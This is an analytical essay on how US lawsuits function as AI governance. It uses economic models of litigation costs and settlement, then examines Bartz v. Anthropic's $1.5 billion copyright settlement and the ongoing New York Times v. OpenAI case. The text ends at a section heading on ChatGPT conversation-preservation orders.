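# Lawsuits as a form of AI governance: how unequal litigation costs shape what AI developers do

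## How the cost of a lawsuit can change what a company does

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and pressures that steer how companies build and release artificial intelligence. In the United States, private lawsuits have become a large part of it. Legislatures have passed few binding rules for AI developers. Legislators introduced 1,080 AI bills across the country in 2025, and most never became law (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026, *AI Regulation Report*). But people who think that an AI product copied their book or injured their child can already sue under much older law. In *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, Jamison and Chelle (2026) describe the courts as an alternative to both Europe's detailed statutes and light federal regulation, but add that litigation is slow and expensive and leaves whoever happens to be in the dispute to shape the rules. Some advocates of AI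 safety still welcome the suits. The physicist Max Tegmark told Axios that they could lead to required tests for specific harms before a company releases a model (*Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026).

More than 99 percent of federal cases and about 90 percent of state cases end without a trial, according to figures that Shavell (2026) cites in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*. Some of these cases settle, some are dropped by plaintiffs, and others are dismissed or transferred by judges. An unknown number of disputes also settle before anyone files a suit. So if lawsuits govern AI companies, they do so largely through what the companies pay, or expect to pay, to get rid of them. A company's exposure is what it expects to lose from legal claims, including damages, legal fees, disclosure and delay. The other side rarely faces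 similar costs. A litigation cost asymmetry is a difference between the two sides in what suing or defending costs them, or in how much of that cost they can bear.

### The stages of a suit, and where the money goes

A civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes an injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court to award money or order the defendant to stop. Filing a complaint is cheap. A federal court can waive the fee for a plaintiff who cannot pay it, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's guide for the public. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the suit on the ground that the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. Lawyers argue this motion on paper, before anyone has to search a server for evidence.

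If the motion fails, the parties usually move on to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data, and witnesses answer questions under oath. The two sides' costs start to diverge at this stage. Whoever receives a discovery request generally pays to comply with it, as Shavell (2003) points out in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, so a request can work as a threat regardless of what it turns up. A novelist who sues over training data may have some contracts and emails to produce, while the developer has the training data, its records of what users typed, and years of engineers' messages.

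After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. If the judge refuses and the parties still cannot settle, they go to trial, where the plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The loser can then appeal, asking a higher court to correct legal errors.

Hannaford-Agor and Waters (2013), in *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*, asked experienced trial lawyers how many hours each stage takes in six ordinary kinds of state case. In a case that went through every stage, trial took between a third and a half of the time and discovery about a fifth to a quarter. The median bill for each side ran from about $43,000 for a car accident to $122,000 for professional malpractice. Nearly all real cases end before trial, and when the trial and later stages are excluded, discovery accounts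 for roughly two-fifths to half of the hours. These estimates are loose, because only 312 of the roughly 6,500 members of the lawyers' association surveyed answered, and many of them had trouble picturing a "typical" case.

Suits against AI companies are much more expensive than that. The Federal Judicial Center (2010), in *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases*, found that costs in federal court rise with the money at stake, the length of the case and requests for electronic records from both sides. A large suit over an AI model is likely to have all three. Lawyers' rates have also risen. Intellectual-property lawyers charged an average of $525 an hour in 2024, a quarter more than in 2022, and $797 at the largest practices, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025). At the higher rate, $10 million pays for about 12,500 hours. Lawyers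 at those practices bill around 1,560 hours a year, so this would pay for about eight of them working full-time on the case for a year.

### What a claim is worth to each side

The standard economic model of a lawsuit uses four numbers: the plaintiff's chance of winning (p), the award if the plaintiff wins (J), and the cost of going to trial for the plaintiff (Cp) and for the defendant (Cd). A plaintiff who cares only about money sues if pJ is greater than Cp. The least this plaintiff will accept in settlement is pJ − Cp, the expected value of a trial after costs. The most the defendant will pay is pJ + Cd, the expected total cost of a trial. Any settlement between these two amounts leaves both sides better off than a trial would.

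Suppose a group of authors has a 20 percent chance of winning $100 million from an AI developer, and a trial would cost the authors $2 million and the developer $10 million. The expected award is $20 million. The authors will accept anything above $18 million, and the developer will pay up to $30 million. Where they settle in that range depends on how they bargain. If they split the difference, they settle at $24 million, which is $4 million more than the expected award, and all of the extra comes from the gap between their legal costs. If the developer's costs were also $2 million, the range would be $18 million to $22 million, and the midpoint would equal the expected award of $20 million.

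Some cases fail to settle because the two sides disagree about p. Shavell shows that a settlement is possible as long as the plaintiff's estimate of the expected award exceeds the defendant's by no more than their combined costs, here $12 million. If the authors put their chances at 35 percent while the developer stays at 20, the authors want at least $33 million and the developer will pay at most $30 million, so they go to trial. A plaintiff's confidence doesn't lead to trial if the defendant shares it, because the defendant will then pay more to settle.

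If the authors' chance of winning is only 1 percent, their expected award is $1 million, which is less than their trial costs, so they would never go through with a trial. The developer still has to respond to the complaint, because a defendant who does not respond loses by default. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, worked through a claim that costs $25 to file and $200 to defend against, with a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. The plaintiff would drop the claim as soon as the defendant put up a defense, but doing so would cost the defendant $200, so a defendant who receives a demand for $180 is better off paying it. By the same reasoning, the developer would pay up to $10 million to end a claim with an expected value of $1 million.

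That last figure is surely too high for most real cases, because it assumes that the developer must spend the whole $10 million before the authors give up. If a motion to dismiss would end the suit for $300,000, the suit's nuisance value is only $300,000, and it rises into the millions only if the claim survives into discovery. Because so much money depends on that early ruling, many states give defendants in speech cases an additional way to seek early dismissal, the anti-SLAPP motion.

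A weak claim can also settle because the defendant cannot tell it from a strong one. In one of Shavell's examples, 90 percent of plaintiffs have lost 100 and the other 10 percent have lost 20, while a trial costs any plaintiff 30 and the defendant 25. The plaintiffs who lost 20 are bluffing, because a trial would cost them more than they could recover. Yet the defendant does best to offer every plaintiff 70, as long as bluffers make up no more than 44 percent of them.

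The amount a company expects to pay for causing harm affects how careful it is. Shavell's 2026 article argues that settlement, which costs a defendant less than losing at trial, can either strengthen or weaken deterrence. In one example, a victim has lost $100,000 and would have to spend $45,000 preparing the case and another $60,000 on a trial, which would cost the injurer $65,000 in addition to damages. If trial were the only option, the victim would lose money by suing, and injurers would have no legal reason to take care. A $90,000 settlement makes the suit worth bringing. But a trial would have cost the injurer $165,000, so in cases where victims would have sued anyway, settlement makes causing harm cheaper. In a second example, the chance of an accident is 50 percent if nobody sues, 2.4 percent if injurers expect to settle for $90,000, and 1.9 percent if they expect a trial that costs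 them $140,000. These figures depend on Shavell's assumption about how well care prevents accidents, but in this example nearly all of the reduction in risk comes from victims being able to sue at all.

### What tilts the costs

American courts normally make each side pay its own lawyers, win or lose. Under the English rule, the loser pays for both. In the $100 million case, that would lower the settlement range from $18–30 million to $10.4–22.4 million, because the authors have an 80 percent chance of owing the full $12 million in fees. The 1 percent claim would disappear, since a developer that defended itself would get its money back. With costs this unequal, a claim fares better under the English rule only if its chance of winning is above 83 percent (Cd divided by the sum of Cd and Cp). These sums also leave out fear, and few individuals would risk owing $12 million, even on a very good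 case. Shavell adds that the English rule tends to make both sides spend more, since each hopes that the other will pay.

Several American arrangements help plaintiffs instead. One is the contingency fee, which a lawyer collects only if the client recovers money, and which is often about a third of the recovery. The client therefore does not have to fund the case. Hannaford-Agor and Waters observe that these lawyers weigh the likely fee against the hours of work before they accept a client. If a case has a 20 percent chance of recovering $100 million, a one-third fee is worth $6.7 million on average, well above the $2 million that the work would cost. The same fee on an even chance of recovering $150,000 is worth $25,000 on average. That is less than the median cost of trying a car-accident case, so a lawyer will probably turn the client away unless an early settlement looks likely.

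Victims tend not to sue over small harms, even those that would be easy to prevent. In Shavell's example, an accident costs its victim $1,000, and the injurer could reduce its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent by spending $10. Suing costs $3,000, so the victim doesn't sue and the injurer doesn't spend the $10. A class action, one suit brought for many people with similar claims, avoids this problem by spreading the cost of suing across those claims. If a million people have each lost $100, none has a claim worth bringing alone, but they can sue together for $100 million.

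Statutory damages, which a statute sets for each violation or each copied work, raise the stakes further because the plaintiff need not prove any actual loss. Across a large class, they can far exceed any provable lost income. The prospect of such damages led to the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the developer of the Claude models. In litigation finance, an outside investor pays the plaintiff's costs in return for a share of any award. This doesn't change the merits of the case, but it lets a plaintiff who would have run out of money during discovery hold out for a sum nearer the top of the settlement range.

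Experience in litigation is an advantage, as money is. Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who go to court once, from repeat players, who litigate similar cases often. A repeat player writes the contract before any dispute arises and has specialists ready when one does. It can accept a loss in one case to do better in later ones, and it benefits from a reputation for never paying off weak claims. While a one-shotter sensibly takes the best offer of money, a repeat player can also try to shape the rules by settling cases likely to set a bad precedent and fighting those likely to set a good one, so published decisions come to favor it. Galanter's evidence included the US government, which took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won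 about 70 percent of the appeals it brought.

AI developers only partly fit Galanter's description of a repeat player. His ideal repeat player has little at stake in any single case, but one ruling on training data could threaten a developer's main product. Developers also face opponents who are repeat players, including class-action law firms and large publishers. Galanter also conceded that a one-shotter with enough money can be a frightening opponent because it has no future dealings to protect.

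### Liability compared with regulation

A regulator tells a company in advance what precautions to take, while liability makes the company pay for harm afterward and leaves it to decide which precautions are worth their price. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether it would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. The first point favors liability wherever companies understand their products better than officials do, which is plausible for AI. The cost of running the system could favor either one, because courts act only when someone sues, but each case is expensive.

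The other two points favor regulation. One is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. For example, a startup with $50 million in assets might sell a product that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so society would gain from a $3 million fix that removed the danger. But the startup can lose at most its $50 million, so its expected liability is only $500,000 and it will not buy the fix. A company with several billion dollars would buy it, though any company is judgment-proof if the catastrophe is large enough.

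Plaintiffs look for a deep pocket, a defendant they choose partly because it can pay a large judgment or settlement. In a suit over a startup's product, the deep pocket may be an investor or a business partner. Adding that defendant to the case helps the victims get paid, but it makes the product safer only if the investor or partner has some say in how the startup builds it.

A company that expects to escape suit has the same weak incentive to prevent harm as one that cannot pay damages. Shavell's example is a factory whose pollution causes cancers that no victim can trace to it, and a chatbot's part in one user's decline may be nearly as hard to prove. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is better in general and that using both is usually best. In the working-paper version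 of the comparison, Shavell (1983) wrote that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. By that standard, a country that relies mainly on lawsuits to control a hazardous technology also needs direct regulation.

### Why liability need not buy safety

In these models, a company can lower its legal bill only by taking more care. A real company's exposure depends on how likely the harm is, how likely the company is to have to pay for it, and how much it would pay. A safer product makes the harm less likely. The company can also use a disclaimer, or a clause in its terms of service that sends disputes to private arbitration, which may reduce only its chance of having to pay.

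Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of causing $100 million in harm, and the company has an even chance of having to pay for that harm if it occurs. The company's expected liability is $10 million. Engineers offer a $3 million fix that would halve the chance of harm, and lawyers offer a $100,000 disclaimer that would halve the chance of paying. Either one cuts expected liability to $5 million, so the company buys the cheaper disclaimer. The fix would then save it only another $2.5 million, which is less than the fix costs. Without the disclaimer, the company would have paid for the fix. The public still faces the full 20 percent risk, although $3 million would have reduced the expected harm by $10 million.

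The fix in this example is a harm-reducing change, one that would lower the risk to people even if nobody could sue. The disclaimer is an exposure-only change, which lowers the company's legal risk but leaves the underlying harm about as likely as before. The distinction is not always clear, because disclaimers sometimes fail in court, and a warning that people read and act on does reduce harm. But judges do give disclaimers weight. Chelle and Ahmad report that a Georgia court emphasized ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers when it ruled for OpenAI in a 2025 defamation suit. Studies of medicine and medical devices provide some evidence of how often companies choose one kind of change over the other.

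Sometimes a lawsuit doesn't change what a company does. Shavell's 2026 model has a threshold below which liability produces no care at all, because paying the occasional claim is cheaper than preventing it. Even a very large settlement can be purely a transfer of money if it concerns something the company has already finished doing.

When a company changes its conduct after a lawsuit, the suit may not be the cause, because companies have other reasons to fix their products. Shavell notes that a firm whose product hurts its customers tends to lose business whether or not they sue. Bad press or a new statute may also arrive at about the same time as the complaint. A court order or settlement term that names the change is good evidence that the suit caused it. A change that the company announces a week after the filing is weaker evidence, and one that it had already planned before the filing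 is weaker still, unless it planned the change because it expected the suit. Settlements make the cause harder to judge because they often keep the defendant's conduct out of public view.

A change is harm-reducing if it would reduce harm even if nobody could sue, whatever the company's motive for making it. For example, a developer might add a safeguard for teenagers only because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, but the change is still harm-reducing if fewer teenagers come to harm. A new sentence in the terms of service forbidding minors to use the product doesn't reduce harm unless somebody enforces it.

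## Bartz v. Anthropic: statutory damages and a $1.5 billion settlement

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Soon after the company was founded in January 2021, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". It used some of the books to train language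 models and planned to keep all of them forever, including those it had decided not to use.

Anthropic had planned to start with a motion to dismiss, but instead asked for early summary judgment on whether the copying was fair use, before Alsup decided whether the three writers could represent anyone else. By then he had seen some of the company's internal messages, which the writers had obtained in discovery.

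### Fair use for training, but not for the pirated library

Fair use in US copyright law lets people copy a protected work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favors a "transformative" use, one that serves a different purpose from the original and does not simply replace it.

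Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, and judged each use of the books separately. He found training highly transformative and compared it to people reading books to learn to write. The authors argued that AI models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right, but answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He added that even if a market for training licenses developed, the law would not entitle authors to the income from it. Anthropic benefited greatly because the authors never alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. The company ran filters between the model and the user to prevent this, and Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

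Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Alsup held that this was fair use as well, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and nobody outside the company received it.

All four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Each download took the place of a sale, and Anthropic had kept books that it no longer meant to train on. Buying a title later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. Alsup sent this part of the case to trial. The surviving claim is a piracy theory, under which a developer is liable for how it obtained a book, whatever it did with the book afterward.

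### From six books to 482,460

Only owners who registered a copyright in time can ask for statutory damages. The award for each work normally starts at $750, but it can be as low as $200 if the infringer reasonably believed that the use was fair, and as high as $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The jury chooses the amount and considers, among other things, what would deter others.

Anthropic had pirated six books by the three plaintiffs, so their own claims were worth $4,500 at the normal minimum and $900,000 at the maximum. Their lawyers eventually valued the work on the case at $27 million, far more than a share of $900,000 could justify.

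Alsup let the case go ahead as a class action on July 17, 2025. He wrote in the *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that without a class there would "likely be no action at all". The Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement* reports that Anthropic's lawyer Douglas Winthrop had argued that statutory damages exist to make each individual case worth bringing. That may hold for a simple case against an ordinary infringer, but it is less convincing for a suit in which the judge found that the defendant had "dodged discovery" about what it had copied.

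The class covered only books from LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic had downloaded the catalogs of those two libraries along with the books, so the plaintiffs could identify the titles and match them to copyright records. Alsup excluded Books3 because it had only file names, some as unhelpful as "math". A book also needed a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. The registration requirement meant that everyone in the class could claim statutory damages.

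Anthropic objected that damages of $150,000 per book for five million books, a total of $750 billion, would be ruinous. Judge Alsup replied that an appeals court had already barred judges from refusing to certify a class because the defendant might owe an enormous sum. Otherwise, he reasoned, a company could escape a class action by copying on a large enough scale.

The final list, which excluded duplicates and unregistered books, had 482,460 works. The table compares possible awards for that list with Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

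| Award per work | Total | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (normal minimum) | $362 million | 26% | 2% |
| About $3,000 (settlement) | $1.45 billion | 103% | 9% |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | $72 billion | 52 times | 4 times |

The settlement was therefore about 2 percent of the maximum. A trial with a 98 percent chance of costing nothing and a 2 percent chance of costing the maximum would have had the same expected cost. More realistically, suppose the jury had a 90 percent chance of choosing $750 per work and a 10 percent chance of choosing $30,000. The expected award would be about $1.8 billion, and the larger verdict would be $14.5 billion, or ten times the company's quarterly revenue. Anthropic would also have had difficulty denying that it acted willfully, since Mann had known that the books were pirated.

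The difference in what each side stood to lose at trial mattered far more here than legal fees. The $27 million covers 34,382 hours of work by the class's lawyers, including hours they expected to spend through February 2027. Even if Anthropic's defense cost several times as much, it would be small next to $1.5 billion. A loss at trial would have cost the authors' lawyers their fees and about $3 million in expenses, while Anthropic might not have survived one. A verdict near the maximum was a powerful threat, although it would have done the authors little extra good because a company with $1.4 billion in quarterly revenue could not easily have paid $72 billion.

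### Why Anthropic could not wait for an appeal

Anthropic had a respectable argument on appeal. Another judge in the same district had just analyzed fair use differently in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which involved the same kind of data. But Alsup had set the trial for December 1, 2025, and an appeal of class certification pauses a case only if a judge orders it, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic filed Rule 23(f) petition to appeal Judge Alsup's class certification* (2025) explained.

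Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to pause the case. It wrote that the appeals court usually takes about three months just to decide whether to hear such an appeal, so the trial might start first. Fact discovery was due to close on August 29 and expert discovery on October 3, and meanwhile the lawyers would be notifying possibly millions of class members. The company called itself the smallest of the many developers using the same books data, and warned of "potentially business-threatening statutory damages". It said the size of the possible award pressured it to settle whether or not it was right about the law.

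Anthropic, as the defendant, had an interest in arguing this, but some authors agreed. Authors Alliance (2025), a group that supports fair use and open access, told the appeals court that many of its members were probably in the class and that certifying the class was a mistake. It feared that the pressure to settle would leave important questions about authors' rights and AI without adequate answers.

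The two sides signed a term sheet that August, before the appeals court had decided whether to take the case. Alsup had argued that a class action would clarify the law for authors and AI companies, but it raised the stakes so much that the parties settled without a ruling on appeal.

### What the settlement required

Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion and gets nothing back if some owners never file a claim. Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each additional work if the list had grown past 500,000, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). The company is paying in four installments, ending in September 2027. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the year after the deal, so the later installments will be much easier to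 pay than they looked at signing.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them. In return, the class gave up its claims over the past downloading, storage and training use of the listed books. The deal does not license future training, as the class's law firm, Lieff Cabraser, stressed in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). Copyright owners can still sue over anything Anthropic does from August 25, 2025, over what its models output at any time, and over books that are not on the list.

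The settlement did not require Anthropic to discard any model. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Martínez-Olguín relied on Anthropic's statement that it had not used LibGen or PiLiMi to train any commercially released model. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both libraries, so the statement implies that those models were not commercially released. The statement does not cover Books3.

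### What the authors and the company made of it

Both sides claimed victory. Justin Nelson, the authors' lead lawyer, said the deal "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners" (*Anthropic to fork over US$1.5 billion in watershed settlement with authors*, Canadian Lawyer). Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, stressed that the court had found training on books to be fair use, "which remains the law today" (*Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*, Reuters via Claims Journal, 2026).

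The settlement binds only its parties, so it requires nothing of other AI companies, though the amount gives their lawyers reason to worry. Alsup's ruling is a trial judge's decision that other judges are free to reject. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 5, 2026, US courts had still not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

Most of the class seemed content with the money. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent, while only 350 members, with 1,802 works, had validly opted out by the deadline. The court also received 54 objections or comments, and many objectors thought $3,000 was too little when the maximum was $150,000. Martínez-Olguín replied that they were ignoring the risks of a trial. The appeals court might have broken up the class, and even a win could have been vulnerable to challenge,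 because courts have questioned whether multibillion-dollar awards built from statutory damages are constitutional.

Other objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources in Claude's answers, join a licensing scheme or stop training on scanned books. These requests would have changed how the company builds its products. Martínez-Olguín rejected them as going beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

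Some of the anger was about who got paid. If a publishing contract is still in force and both sides file claims, author and publisher split the money equally by default. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, estimates that the publisher Bloomsbury could collect about $21 million for its 14,087 titles on the list. It also quotes an author who will get nothing for three books because the publisher never registered them. Authors in that position can still sue, but without timely registration they cannot claim statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss, which might be the price of one book.

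Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observed that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. Martínez-Olguín declined to consider those objections because outsiders lack standing.

The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and then for $187.5 million. The judge awarded them about $101.6 million, nearly four times the value of their hours at normal rates. That leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work, according to a calculation reported by Writer Beware. Two groups of outside lawyers then appealed over fees. On August 31 a class member also appealed, challenging the payouts, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. The class member's appeal could delay payment.

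### What changed in how developers get books

Anthropic made its biggest change before the suit. In February 2024, six months before the complaint, it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal trouble as possible. That spring he emailed major publishers about licenses, but he let those conversations lapse and bought printed books in bulk instead.

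Fear of a lawsuit probably led Anthropic to switch from pirated to purchased books, though the Bartz complaint cannot have been the cause. Alsup quoted internal evidence that the company had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Authors had already sued OpenAI, Meta and Google in the summer of 2023. Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" when it stopped training on the pirated copies, and it looked for purchased books of the same quality to make up for it. The company therefore accepted a worse model for a while and spent many millions of dollars to reduce its legal exposure before anyone had sued it over books.

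Anthropic did not delete the pirated copies until the settlement required it to. The deletion and the payment are the only changes the case clearly caused.

Anthropic's new practice of buying books does not necessarily help authors. Many of the books it bought were secondhand, and Alsup noted that a buyer of used copies need not pay the author. Buying used copies protects the company from the piracy theory, but the money goes to a bookseller, so for those books' authors it is close to an exposure-only change.

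There is even less evidence that the case led to more licensing. Alsup mentioned that another large technology company had licensed books from a major publisher for training, but that deal came before his ruling. The settlement contains no license, and Anthropic announced no new way of acquiring books in its statement on final approval, as Reuters reported it. If anything, the ruling weakened the authors' bargaining position, because a developer in Alsup's court could buy a used paperback, scan it and train on it without permission. A developer might still pay for a license to get clean digital files or protection in case another judge ruled differently. Licensing deals after 2025 would therefore not show, on their own, that this case caused them.

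The case did make piracy expensive. The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $214 for each of the seven million pirated copies. Buying every copy new for $20 would have cost Anthropic $140 million, less than a tenth as much. But piracy gave Anthropic the books in 2021 and 2022, when it was a young company racing to build its first models. Nobody knows what that head start was worth. If it was worth more than the settlement, piracy paid off for Anthropic, and a young developer with few assets might make the same choice.

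### Whether this counts as governing AI

The $1.5 billion settlement is a kind of governance because it discourages AI companies from downloading pirate libraries. No statute written for AI has produced a comparable penalty. But a model trained on purchased books will behave like one trained on pirated copies of the same books, and will be just as likely to give dangerous advice or invent facts. The outcome is a partial success in protecting authors' property, but it does very little to change what AI systems do.

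The only part of the case that concerns a model's behavior is the filter that stopped Claude from reproducing books. Alsup gave the filter a lot of weight, so other developers have a good reason to build one. Anthropic already had its filter, and the settlement doesn't require the company to keep it, though copyright owners can sue if it fails.

The outcome also depended on details unrelated to how much harm anyone suffered. Authors could sue together if their book was in a library with a good catalog and somebody had registered the copyright in time, but those whose books were only in Books3 had no class to join. A regulator deciding what AI companies owe writers would probably not use these criteria.

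### The suits that followed

Other plaintiffs were already suing over pirated books. In its July 2025 motion, Anthropic listed eight parallel class actions against companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. It described all of them as depending on whether fair use covers training, including training on data from pirate sites. Two of the eight came soon after Alsup's fair use ruling, one against Microsoft the next day and one against OpenAI six days after that. The Microsoft complaint came too soon to have been a response to the ruling, so plaintiffs evidently had the idea of suing over pirated books before Alsup endorsed it.

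The settlement put a dollar value on piracy claims. "This is just the start", said Rachel Geman, one of the class's lead lawyers, in a July 2026 statement from Lieff Cabraser. Reuters counted "dozens" of copyright suits over AI training that month. Eight more AI copyright suits followed in November 2026 alone, according to Harfield (2026) in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a roundup for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. These counts cover all kinds of AI copyright claims. Fewer suits rest on piracy, but no firm figure is available.

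The most direct imitators are 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement and sued Anthropic. They gave up $3,000 a book in the hope that a jury will award them far more, and they can build on Alsup's ruling. Their suits lend some support to Winthrop's argument that statutory damages can make a case worth bringing without a class. But they pose a much smaller threat to Anthropic than the class did. If the owners of all 1,802 works withdrawn from the settlement on time sued and won the maximum, Anthropic would owe $270 million, or about a day and a half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

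## New York Times v. OpenAI: years of discovery between well-funded parties

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft on December 27, 2023. The authors in *Bartz* sued Anthropic eight months later and agreed to settle within about a year. Both sides in the Times case can afford to keep litigating, and it has run for almost three years. As of early November 2026, the judge had still not decided whether training on news articles is fair use.

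The Times says the companies copied millions of its articles to train chatbots that now compete with it. Bergen (2023) reported that the complaint alleged billions of dollars in damages but didn't ask for a specific sum. CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024) reports that the Times also wants OpenAI to destroy AI models and training data. Destroying them would hurt OpenAI far more than the *Bartz* settlement hurt Anthropic, which gave up its pirated files but kept its models.

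Other publishers have sued too. Together they assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If every work qualified for statutory damages, the normal minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

### The rulings so far

Early in 2024 both defendants asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. According to the New York Times Company's annual report for 2025, the court ruled on March 26, 2025, thirteen months after OpenAI filed its motion. It dismissed the claim of unfair competition and the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that, among other things, forbids removing copyright notices from a work. The other disputed claims survived, including one that the companies contributed to infringement by others. A week later a judicial panel combined the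 case with other suits against OpenAI.

The court dismissed further claims in August 2026, according to OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, but the main copyright claim remains. In September OpenAI filed its arguments on fair use, and Microsoft asked for judgment on the same ground (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers opposed them in October (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). At this stage OpenAI also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded a key study without disclosing it. The court granted OpenAI's motion to strike, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

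*Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that the docket, the court's list of filings and orders, had more than 1,300 entries by mid-May 2026. That is an average of more than ten a week since the complaint.

### What the Times has spent

The Times reports its spending on AI litigation separately from its other legal costs because, according to its first-quarter results (The New York Times Company, 2026), these suits are unusual and of little use in judging how the business is doing. The figures for the first two quarters of each year come from that release and from PPC Land (2026). TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time* gives the cost for the third quarter of 2025. The cost for the third quarter of 2026 comes from a Japanese trade report, 久遠 (2026), *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*, and the revenue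 for that quarter comes from Katz (2026), *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*.

| Quarter | AI litigation costs | Compared with revenue | Compared with operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $4.4 million | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Second, 2025 | $3.5 million | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Third, 2025 | $2.4 million | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| First, 2026 | $4.2 million | 0.6% | 4.6% |
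| Second, 2026 | $4.6 million | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Third, 2026 | $3.8 million | 0.5% | 3.1% |

Spending in these six quarters, which leave out the last three months of 2025, totals $22.9 million. The 2026 figures probably include the costs of a second suit, which the Times filed against the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025. At the $797 an hour that the largest intellectual-property practices charge, an average quarter's spending would pay for about a dozen full-time lawyers.

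A small newspaper could not afford these legal costs, but the Times easily can. It had $1.22 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026, enough to keep paying them at the current rate for about 80 years. Unlike the class's lawyers in *Bartz*, who needed a recovery to get paid, the Times can treat litigation as an ordinary business expense.

The size of the claims also makes a settlement harder to reach, because even a small disagreement about the law can outweigh the savings from avoiding a trial. Suppose $8.1 billion is at stake and finishing the case would cost the two sides a combined $100 million. If the publishers put their chance of winning at 42 percent and the defendants put it at 40 percent, their estimates of the expected award differ by $162 million, which is more than the $100 million a settlement would save.

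A favorable precedent would also help the Times sue Perplexity and license its articles, so it is worth more to the Times than the damages in this case, and an unfavorable one would hurt it more than losing them. OpenAI has a similar interest in a precedent that favors its side. In *Bartz*, the threat of ruin led to a settlement before an appeals court could rule. The Times and OpenAI can afford to litigate until one does, and its ruling would be useful to everyone else who needs to know the law.

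### The orders to keep and hand over ChatGPT conversations

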